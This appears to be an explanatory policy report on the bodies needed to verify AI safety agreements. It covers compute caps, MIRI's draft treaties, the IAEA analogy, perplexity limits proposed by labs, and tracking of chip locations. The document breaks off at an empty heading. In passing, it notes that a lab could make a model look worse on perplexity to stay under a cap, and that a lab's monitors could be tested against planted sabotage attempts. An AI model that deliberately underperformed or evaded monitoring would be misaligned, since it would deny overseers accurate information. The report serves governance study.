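# AI Safety Proposals That Depend on Verification Bodies Not Yet Built

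## The working parts of a verification body

Verification means checking that someone else is following a rule. Harack's examples in *AI Verification* (2026) include a parent making sure a child has brushed its teeth and a state monitoring a nuclear-armed rival. Verification has mattered in AI policy since about 2023, when governments began to worry seriously about frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Researchers, officials and companies have since proposed treaties that cap the size of new models, systems for tracking AI chips, licences for developers and outside audits of companies. All of these proposals need someone competent to check compliance, and often no such body exists yet.

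A verification body is an organisation with the mandate, staff, tools and access to check whether parties comply with an agreement. Two well-known examples are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). No international organisation has comparable powers over AI. This gap matters most between rivals. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance*, the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether its members can tell that the others comply.

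### Inspection, audit, evaluation and licensing

People use these four words loosely, and a proposal that offers one of them sometimes needs another.

An inspector checks compliance on site for a state or an international body. At a nuclear fuel store, an IAEA inspector compares the facility's ledgers with the state's reports to the agency, then counts and weighs the items, measures their radiation and sends a few samples to a laboratory. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* likens this accounting to a bank audit.

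An auditor also compares claims with evidence, but is usually hired by the company under examination and judges it against a standard, as when an accountant signs off a firm's annual accounts. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors with access to an AI developer's internal records, staff and models to confirm that the company does what its safety policy promises. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

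A model evaluation measures what an AI model can do or tends to do, whether or not any rule applies to it. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release and have found problems that the developers then fixed. A test score counts as verification only when a rule sets the acceptable score and someone has confirmed that the tested model is the one customers get. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists that confirmation among the main difficulties when countries evaluate each other's models.

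A licence is permission that someone must get before acting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require approval and monitoring for any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. FLOP are the arithmetic steps in a training run, and their number is the usual measure of its size. The office that grants a licence still needs inspectors, auditors or test results to learn whether the holder follows the licence's conditions.

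### Six parts and one invented rule

Every verification body needs six things: a legal mandate, declarations from the parties it checks, instruments, trained people, a right of access, and a procedure for attaching consequences to its findings. To illustrate what each one does, suppose a rule bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the threshold Scher and colleagues set for their outright ban.

AI policy often measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 working on 8-bit numbers at half its rated speed performs roughly 10^15 FLOP a second, so one chip would take a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP. A thousand chips would take twelve days, and ten thousand would take 28 hours. The limit is low enough that, by the estimates Scher and colleagues use, both DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B,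 at about 5 × 10^24, would have exceeded it. A company with 10,000 H100s might say it uses them only to answer customers' queries.

The mandate is the legal text that sets whom the rule binds and who may check compliance. If the company trained a model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP in March and trained it further with another 6 × 10^23 in June, only a binding definition can settle whether that was one run over the limit or two runs under it. Without one, a verification body can report how much compute was used but cannot call it a violation. A treaty binds only once it enters into force, which can be well after governments sign it. Even then, the detailed rules need a legal basis. The general rules for IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of accounting, measurement and inspection of nuclear material, bind a state only once its own agreement with the agency incorporates them.

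A declaration is the inspected party's own report of what it has and does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the owners and users of large amounts of AI compute declare which clusters of chips they own and what they ran on them. Even a false declaration is useful, because inspectors can test it. If a company declares that certain chips answered queries from 1 March to 29 May, then logs, power readings or an engineer who talks to inspectors might contradict it. Without a declaration, inspectors have nothing to compare with what they see, and the company can fit its story to whatever they find.

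Instruments have to distinguish chips that train models from chips that answer queries. In the method Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the company keeps a register of what its chips did, and a verifier re-runs a sample of that work in a data centre that both sides trust, then adds up the hours to check that too few remain for a forbidden run. The invented rule makes this very hard, because the forbidden run takes only 28 of the 2,160 hours in ninety days. Accounts that leave 1.3% of the chip-hours unexplained therefore leave room for a violation. Baker and colleagues built their methods for thousands of high-end chips working for months, which on the same arithmetic is at least ten times the compute at issue here. They expect small activities to go undetected within the margins of error of power meters and similar sensors.

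Scher and Thiergart favour another tool, which slows the data links between groups of chips so that the groups can answer queries but cannot efficiently train a model together. Their example uses groups of 128 chips, but 128 H100s working alone reach 10^24 FLOP in about 90 days, so this rule would need smaller groups or a second check. Without any instruments, the inspectors can still count the chips and confirm that the company owns 10,000 of them.

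A verification body also needs data-centre inspectors who are independent of the AI company and understand training code well enough to notice when somebody has written it to fool the re-run. For auditors, Brundage and colleagues ask for disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing, presumably because both sides want the same few experts. Without independent experts, the body would rely on the company's engineers to explain the readings, so the company would in effect be checking itself.

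A right of access lets inspectors enter a site even when the company doesn't want them there. Its strongest form is the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site at the request of a state that suspects a violation. Under their START nuclear arms treaties, the United States and Russia inspected each other instead of using a separate organisation, an arrangement called party-on-party inspection. Russia halted those inspections in August 2022. The legal limits on warheads remained, as did people who knew how to inspect, and both governments said they would still respect the limits. But it became harder to confirm that they did (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). In the invented case, an inspector without access has satellite pictures and estimates of power use, which can show that a data centre is busy but little about what it is running.

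The last part is an agreed response to what inspectors find. Suppose they have everything above and still cannot explain 2% of the chip-hours. This would neither clear the suspect nor prove a violation, and it is probably the most common result under this rule. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating steps for such cases: ask for clarification, investigate more closely, demand more intrusive checks, demand a temporary halt to the chips, and impose partial penalties. Without an agreed order, each step becomes a new negotiation with the suspect, who needs 28 hours to finish a run. One body can find a violation and another punish it, as with the IAEA, which cannot itself act against a state and whose board refers serious cases to the UN Security Council.

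### Correct and complete

A declaration is incorrect if something in it is false, and incomplete if it omits activity that the rule covers, known as undeclared activity. To test correctness, inspectors check each item in the declaration. To test completeness, they must show that there is no undeclared activity anywhere in the country. If the company's 10,000 chips did exactly what the company declared, its declaration is correct, but a thousand undeclared chips in a rented warehouse could still break the rule in twelve days.

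In its safeguards glossary the IAEA splits the task into three aims for a state whose whole nuclear programme it covers: to detect the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activity in the state as a whole. Baker and colleagues began from an IAEA framework and arrived at four goals for AI:

1. The declared uses of the chips took place as described.
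2. Those uses comply with the rule.
3. The declared clusters did nothing else on the side.
4. There are no hidden clusters.

The first two goals concern what is in the declaration, and the last two concern what is missing from it. Baker and colleagues argue that a regime is about as strong as its weakest goal, because a sensible cheat picks the route least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch a false log nine times in ten but a hidden warehouse only one time in five, they will catch a careful cheat one time in five. The exception they note is that several violations, each too small to notice, may add up to a large one.

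Even in the nuclear field, with all its experience, confirming that a state has declared everything is still harder than checking what it has declared. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the IAEA's results for the 137 states that have granted it extra information and access on top of a full safeguards agreement. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. Auditors of a single company face a smaller version of this problem, since they have to confirm that they have not missed any relevant system, training run or internal process. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. It arises at high levels of assurance, and they judge the top two of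 their four levels not yet feasible.

### Three clocks and four questions

The time a verification body takes to become useful has three parts. The first runs from the proposal until the body legally exists, which for a treaty body is usually when the treaty enters into force. The second lasts until the first inspection, and the third until the body can find undeclared activity.

The IAEA was founded in 1957. The US Department of Energy (2021) dates the exposure of Iraq's covert weapons programme to 1991, and in 1999 the agency concluded for the first time that all the nuclear material in a state was in peaceful use. Inspection and detection together therefore took 42 years to develop. That probably overstates the difficulty, because the agency had concentrated on declared sites and began its programme to check whether states' declarations were complete only in 1993. A body that looked for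 hidden activity from the start might do much better.

Setup lag is the time from the decision to create a verification body to findings that others can rely on. Its length depends on the rule being verified. If states mostly care about known sites, the lag may end soon after the first inspections. If one hidden warehouse could defeat a cap, the lag also includes the time needed to detect such a site. Scher and Thiergart think that most of the methods they survey need years of research first, though physical access can often substitute for missing technology, and governments could start the research before they sign an agreement. Nobody knows how many years the research would take. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports expert estimates for checks built into the hardware that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

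Applying all this to a particular proposal means asking four questions: who checks, with what right, with what tool, and by when? The right includes the mandate, the access and the power to trigger consequences. The tool includes the declarations that give an instrument something to test. Answering "by when" requires a date for each timeline.

Proposals fall into three groups by how they deal with the question of who would do the verifying. Many assume that a body will exist. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes developers notifying their government or "a designated international body" of large training runs, but does not describe that body further. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* covers ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres, and leaves the institution's powers, its decisions and its handling of violations to future work. Baker and colleagues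 say that they study the protocols and not the organisations that would run them. This division of labour is reasonable, since nobody can staff an inspectorate without knowing what its inspectors will do, but it means that the methods could be ready long before anyone has the right to use them.

Scher and colleagues do design a verification body. Their draft treaty would create an executive council, led at first by the United States and China, and a technical body to coordinate the checks. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to chips. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist, and offer a staged version that starts with confidence-building measures.

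A third group asks others to create a body. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up an "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit modeled on the US board that oversees company auditors. The government would approve its standards, and the non-profit could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation.

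## Treaty proposals and the inspectorate they assume

Most treaty proposals for AI stay at the level of principle. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* is a partial exception. It includes a plain-English treaty for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, but its author calls the note work in progress and has no current plans to pursue the research further. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers want governments to halt the race to superintelligence, released a draft agreement in November 2025 and published it again in conference proceedings in July 2026. Its fifteen articles, nearly all with commentary, are detailed enough to show what inspectors would do day to day.

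### The MIRI draft, step by step

Two bodies would run the treaty, the Executive Council and the Coalition Technical Body. The Council, whose first members are the United States and China, sets policy, provides the budget, approves challenge inspections and appoints the head of the Technical Body. It acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. The Technical Body starts with seven divisions, one each for tracking chips and chip factories, verifying what chips are doing, controlling research, collecting information from governments, testing models, administration and law.

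The Technical Body mostly coordinates. The United States and China send their own inspectors and use their own intelligence services, and the Technical Body passes everything it learns to both countries. Although the proposal borrows vocabulary from the IAEA, this arrangement is closer to the START treaties, under which the parties inspected each other.

Within 120 days of the treaty entering into force, each government must find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory, bring it into a declared facility and send the Technical Body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and network connections. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so nearly all hobbyists fall below the threshold. Owners keep their chips. Large data centres stay where they are and are monitored, but owners of small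 clusters may have to move their chips to a larger building and use them remotely. Every move requires 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval.

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to meet their draft treaty's 120-day deadline in full. In an appendix, they expect monitors to reach clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the remaining ones, between 16 and 100, only by year 2. A government that kept to this schedule could therefore be in breach of Article V for more than a year.

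They argue that most of the world's chips sit in a few very large sites, so the early dates matter most. That is reasonable, but the small clusters are not harmless. By their figures, 100 H100s need 117 days to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP. Someone with slightly fewer chips who ignored the reporting order could finish about six forbidden runs in a row before the two years were up.

The limit on post-training, which means further training of an existing model, has a similar problem. Developers have released the weights of many powerful models and cannot take them back, so the draft bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP to stop people from improving those models much. The drafters chose 16 chips as the largest unmonitored set partly because 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but the same unmonitored chips would reach 10^23 in ten weeks. The drafters say the number of chips may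 have to come down, perhaps to 8, which would lengthen the ten weeks to about twenty.

For any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the government concerned must send the Technical Body the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. One inspector from the United States and one from China then check on site that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. Both must give written approval before training starts.

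A thousand H100s can complete a run at the bottom of the band in less than three hours, so one mid-sized data centre could generate several requests a day. The Technical Body can raise the lower threshold or presume approval for whole classes of work, such as medical AI, and it would probably have to do both quickly. Somebody also has to write the list of approved techniques before anyone can sign anything.

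The parties accept continuous checks on chip use at every declared cluster, through inspectors, cameras, power measurements and other instruments. If the Technical Body decides that these checks cannot rule out forbidden work, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors or another approved method must keep confirming that they stay off. Chip factories must likewise stop production if nobody can track their output.

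Several of these jobs need staff on the first day. The parties would need people to:

- go to the largest data centres and make sure nobody drives chips out of them;
- approve or refuse each training run above 10^22 FLOP;
- decide which chips must go dark, and watch them;
- follow new chips from the factory to a declared site;
- approve transfers, because consolidation begins immediately.

The first registers are not due for four months, and tests of finished models can build up slowly.

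If no inspectors have been hired, all training in the monitored band stops, as do any chips and factories that nobody can verify. People who fear superintelligence would see this as the right way for the system to fail. But it would be very expensive for chip owners, who would press their governments to approve requests in bulk, and approving everything would be worse than having no inspectors. Scher and colleagues propose that governments prepare before the treaty binds them by tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, fitting out secure sites and training personnel. They also point out that permanent inspection has a precedent, since the US nuclear regulator already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. These preparations make sense, but the treaty would depend from its first day on lengthy work that no treaty requires.

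Hidden clusters are the hardest part. A government that suspects one can ask for a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call. But the Council can call an inspection only by consensus, and the draft doesn't require a member to stand aside when the suspect site is its own. The draft would let China and the United States, the two countries where a hidden cluster would matter most, each block inspections within its own borders.

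The proposed remedy is for each power's own intelligence service to keep looking whatever the Council decides. A state with credible evidence may also act alone, starting with sanctions and using sabotage or military strikes only as a last resort. This might well deter Washington and Beijing from cheating each other, but it does much less for the other members, few of whom could find a hidden data centre in either country or do anything about it.

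### The version published with the book

Another version of the treaty accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* shares much of its wording and most of its numbers with the later paper, but has a different inspectorate. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with its own staff, a conference in which every member has a vote, and a council of 15. The two texts give these answers to the four questions:

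| | Scher and colleagues | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | US and Chinese inspectors, with the Coalition Technical Body coordinating | The agency's own staff |
| With what right? | Continuous checks at declared clusters; challenge inspections if the whole Council agrees | Monitoring of declared clusters; challenge inspections if a majority of the council agrees |
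| With what tool? | Registers, instruments at the chips, interviews, auditors from the US and China, both powers' intelligence | Inventories, on-site inspections, interviews, auditors from the agency, intelligence that members volunteer |
| By when? | Clusters declared within 120 days; no monitored run without both inspectors' approval | Clusters declared within 120 days; a monitored run may start after 30 days without an answer |

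The last row matters most for a body that does not exist yet. In the book's version, a request is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, so an agency with no staff would approve every request by default. Even a tiny office could prevent that by sending notices that it needs more time, since there is no limit on extensions, but it would be delaying the runs without checking them. The later draft reverses the default, so no run may start if there are no inspectors.

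The book acknowledges that its writers are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law. A note adds that the IAEA was more than a decade old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gave it new work. AI has no such organisation, so the proposed treaty has to commit its members to creating one.

Both versions allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to all aluminium smelters, because a smelter's enormous power draw could conceal a data centre. If those visits counted as challenge inspections, visiting 60 smelters in one country would use up three years' allowance. The council can change the limit, by majority vote under the book's *Article X* and by consensus in the later draft. In both versions, the inspected country also has a say in who is on the team.

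Majority voting prevents any member of the book's council from vetoing action against itself. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold seats, but the other ten members could outvote them. For the same reason, it is harder to imagine the United States or China signing. Verification under the later draft would be less independent, but its two founding members already have satellites, spies and engineers. Scher and colleagues say the arrangement aims to give each power the assurance it needs while limiting its autonomy as little as possible. It would also be faster to set up, because the two governments already employ much of the staff it needs.

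Verifying the ban on research requires a different kind of inspector. Under the book's *Article IX*, agency staff could interview people who used to do forbidden research, track their employment and whereabouts, and sit as permanent auditors inside risky organisations. The later draft has the United States and China conduct the interviews and supply the auditors, and it omits the provision on whereabouts. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 people and attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000. A few hundred officials could plausibly interview the first group, but the second would be much harder to cover. The drafters also expect that a project with only a few researchers and ordinary computers could escape notice.

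### An "IAEA for AI"

The comparison with the IAEA became popular in 2023. That May, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, argued that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the IAEA, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. In June the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he would favour such an agency, but that only member states could create it.

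*International Governance of Civilian AI*, published by Robert Trager and colleagues in August 2023, proposes an international body that would check how governments regulate AI and certify the jurisdictions that meet its standards. Member states would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified jurisdictions and restrict chip exports to them. The body could be small because it would inspect regulators, who would oversee the companies themselves. It would not work in countries without a competent regulator.

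*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how an agency might grow from existing institutions. Governments' AI safety institutes would begin by testing frontier models together, then develop their network, agree on safeguards at international summits and start to monitor compliance. They would not try out data-centre audits and inspections until the fifth and last phase. Countries would have an incentive to join because those outside the regime could not import the best chips.

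In Belfield's proposal, the institutes, and later the agency, would do the checking. Their right to check would come from control of the chip supply, and their tools would include usage reports as well as audits. Belfield says the institutions he describes may take years or decades to build. The MIRI draft needs inspectors at data centres on its first day, while Belfield's plan introduces them last.

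The analogy with nuclear inspection has much to support it, and by some measures AI should be easier to monitor than uranium. Belfield notes that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Frontier training also needs huge buildings and a lot of power, and perhaps five to ten companies can afford it.

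A bomb needs about as much uranium today as it did in 1957, but a given level of AI needs less computation every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three annually. To keep restricting the same capabilities, inspectors would have to lower their cluster threshold from 16 chips to about 5 after one year and to less than one after three, a pace no inspectorate could sustain for long. Belfield accepts this too, and says the institutions he proposes would make much less sense if algorithms improved a great deal or if training spread over many sites.

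MIRI proposes a ban on research to hold down the factor of three. This may be the best available answer, but it weakens the analogy with the IAEA that it is meant to preserve. IAEA inspectors account for material, which they can weigh, and their job does not include checking whether a country's physicists have had new ideas.

How well the analogy holds also depends on the compute threshold. Belfield uses 10^26 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s would take about four months to reach, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres of that size. At 10^24 FLOP, 100 of these chips would be enough over the same period, and they think clusters smaller than that may become quite difficult to find. They also think smugglers have probably already moved between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A high limit is much easier to verify, but it permits more dangerous models,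 and MIRI thinks it permits far too much.

Another objection is that the nuclear regime did not stop every state from building weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the NPT and built them, and North Korea left it and did the same. Most people still consider the treaty a success because there are fewer nuclear states than there might have been. Partial success would not be enough for MIRI, which believes that one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. The drafters concede that precedent shows only that governments can set up such mechanisms, and does not guarantee that they will work. Their draft adds threats of force to compensate, so it depends on states being willing to carry out those threats based on inspectors' reports.

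The NPT let five states keep their weapons and pointed the IAEA mainly at everyone else, whereas an AI treaty has to begin by inspecting the two strongest powers. START is the better precedent, and Scher and colleagues use it. Its members carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years after the 1991 treaty took effect, but it took nine years of intermittent negotiation to reach. The drafters of an AI treaty would build on a 2024 agreement between the United States and China that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons. That agreement is a statement of intent and does not provide for inspectors.

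Inspectors who read training code could also steal it, and the drafters list leaks among the drawbacks of their plan. The Technical Body's staff would view data under supervision, with every access logged, and could not take storage devices off the site. At military sites, the drafters would give foreigners less access and rely more on instruments, though they admit that unequal treatment might look unfair. Even with these measures, a skilled inspector could still remember what he read and leak it.

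### Limits without an inspectorate

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They said developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI labs to agree on these limits.

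The yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had argued eight days earlier that labs should compare models by how well they predict text. A language model reads one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the N tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

loss L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^L.

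A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models score lower. OpenAI measures this after pretraining, the first stage of training, and published its figures.

A limit on perplexity would catch some progress that a limit on FLOP misses, because a lab that finds a more efficient way to pretrain can reach a lower perplexity with the same compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one tracking measure among several, and quotes an employee of the evaluator METR who thinks it is much better than compute alone for this reason.

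Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, offered to collaborate and listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. He argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Labs could also easily game it, and a cap on loss would push them to put even more effort into reinforcement learning.

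Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares open-weight reasoning models whose base models are equally good. Their scores on a broad capability index still rose 52% as fast as the frontier did, with a range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading labs, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially once a cap had made later training the main way to improve. Kaplan's third drawback gives a reason to expect a smaller slowdown.

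A lab's figure is also hard to check. Companies normally want their models to score well, but a company near the cap would want a worse score, and it is much easier to make a model look bad at predicting text than good. An outside checker would need the base model, a fixed set of test texts, and a common unit, since models that cut text into different tokens get different perplexities for equally good predictions. The checker would also need a way to know that the company had no better model than the one it submitted.

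Deciding that the safeguards are good enough to go past the limit is the harder job, and neither principle identifies who would do it. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan, each lab would adopt the common limits and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. On that description, the lab itself would make the promise, measure the loss and declare the milestone met. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

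A published limit lets employees, journalists and rivals see when a company crosses it, and a milestone can be specific enough for an outsider to check. If a milestone required a lab's monitors to catch 99 of 100 planted sabotage attempts, an outsider could plant the attempts. A milestone like "We understand our models well enough" is too vague to test. The proposal's value depends almost entirely on whether the labs write testable milestones and let anyone else run the tests.

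Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that no one, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. This is partly why their treaty caps FLOP. An inspector can learn, with difficulty, to count chips and add up hours, but in their view no one is fit to judge whether safeguards are adequate, because the field does not yet have the science that would require. This is a strong argument against granting a permanent licence to proceed. It is a weaker argument against using safeguard tests as a reason to stop, because a lab's failure on a simple test of its own monitors is useful information whatever the state of the science.

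The labs' approach is much faster than the treaties because it needs no ratification and no new organisation. Anthropic's loss curve appeared twelve days after OpenAI's. But the curves are declarations, and no one has yet given an outside inspector the right to test them.

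## Monitoring AI chips and the instruments it needs

Most proposals for checking a lab's declarations start with its chips. The Oxford Martin School explains that AI needs data, algorithms and compute, and only compute is physical hardware that an inspector can count. It adds that chips built for AI are so much faster for this work than ordinary ones that a serious project needs them.

Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could prove a training run stayed under a FLOP limit, but someone would still have to work out whether the limit made anyone safer.

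Verifiers must locate AI chips, confirm that they stay where they are, determine what the chips computed, and show that nobody left any out. Verifiers could start on the first two tasks with existing tools. The third needs instruments that mostly do not exist, and the fourth depends heavily on spies and informants.

### Where the chips are

The simplest way to monitor AI chips is to send inspectors to data centres, where they could count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. According to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's 2024 report, governments could begin this almost immediately with current technology, if they let each other's inspectors in.

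Random sampling reduces the work of checking registered chips. If a company has registered 150,000 chips and 1% are missing, inspectors who check 300 random serial numbers have a 95% chance of finding at least one that is missing. At a minute per chip, this takes five hours. But the missing 1% is 1,500 chips, enough to exceed the hypothetical limit of 10^24 FLOP in about eight days. For the same chance of detecting a shortfall of 100 chips, inspectors would have to check about 4,400 serial numbers, which would take one person about nine working days. These calculations are valid only if nobody has replaced the missing chips with convincing dummies.

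The other method works remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. An answer within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. If a server in Singapore gets such an answer, the chip cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. A quick answer is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, because nothing can make it look nearer than it is while the key stays secret. A slow answer proves little, because a slow network can also cause the delay.

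Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's cryptographic key could fake its location, and today's chips were not built to resist a well-resourced state. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a chip in a crate cannot respond to a location check. It suggests using timed signals as a first line of detection and following up anomalies by video or on site.

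*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), rates tracking methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It favours a central system of timed signals, with physical inspections to investigate leads, over video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software. Signals also scale better than visits. CSET has reservations about the system, though. It expects the system to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but thinks its shortcomings have received too little attention.

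The cost of location verification is somewhat uncertain. IAPS's older paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years, while CSET calls the cost feasible but non-trivial. Inspectors who follow up leads presumably account for some of the difference.

Part of such a system is already running. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. Customers use it to prove the identity and location of their chips for government audits, and Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia will now require it of "neoclouds" (firms that rent out computing capacity) outside the United States. It will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American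 technology’* that this is a change for Nvidia, which used to oppose tighter controls.

Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the tool could stop smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), but it confirmed that the data could indicate which country a chip is in. The tool probably can't stop smuggling on its own, since a smuggler has no reason to run it. The requirement still has some value, because a neocloud that cannot account for its chips gives investigators somewhere to start. But 100,000 is also the low end of the range that Scher and colleagues gave for chips already smuggled into China.

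Location checks are the most advanced part of chip monitoring. Counting and cameras exist, and software checks run on part of one company's fleet. No one has yet built a remote check that a determined government could not fool.

### The law and the agency behind it

The US Congress is considering making such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. As drafted, it accepts facility inspections, company attestations or timed signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's own people told him otherwise. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's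 Doubts* (2026), citing an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, reports his account that they never put it in writing but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". His account is easy to believe, since Fleet Intelligence already does some of this.

The bill has bigger weaknesses than feasibility. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, identifies two problems in the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. On-site audits need only be "periodic", which gives an owner time to clean up before a predictable visit. The Commerce Department also has a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department need only require one mechanism from the list, and it chooses which. If it chose attestations, the law would produce declarations with no one to check them.

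The bill's supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill, whose final text was expected in December 2026. If this version became law that month, the deadline would fall in December 2027, 31 months after the bill first appeared, which is quick compared with treaties. But the requirement applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it apparently wouldn't cover chips that are already abroad and stay with their current owners.

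Someone also has to act on the results, and in the United States that is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained and says this has made cracking down on smuggling almost impossible. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after they are first exported.

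Reformers have mostly tried to work around this weakness. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) suggested that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership. CSET would have a third party, certified by BIS, run the servers, and would make one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. At first, companies would choose their own methods, and BIS could impose the best one after a testing period. That is sensible, but the testing adds to the setup lag.

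The caseload for monitoring AI chips is large. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, highlights the Singapore firm Megaspeed, reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth between 2022 and 2025, enough to buy about 147,000 H100 chips at 2025 prices, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China. C4ADS searched only six months of government records for diverted chips, and says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believes smugglers are moving computers containing Nvidia's chips, but maintained that his company had complied with the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

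Knowing where every chip is would not reveal who uses it. A customer in a restricted country can rent chips in a permitted one, so the Commerce Department announced a remote-access rule on 16 November, as IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported. Nvidia says it is applying the rule worldwide. Chips sold legally to China raise a similar problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that sellers' licences require them to document downstream users and prevent unauthorised remote access. According to the report, checking end use inside China is structurally very difficult because shell companies can hide the real user and China deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military work.

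### What the chips computed

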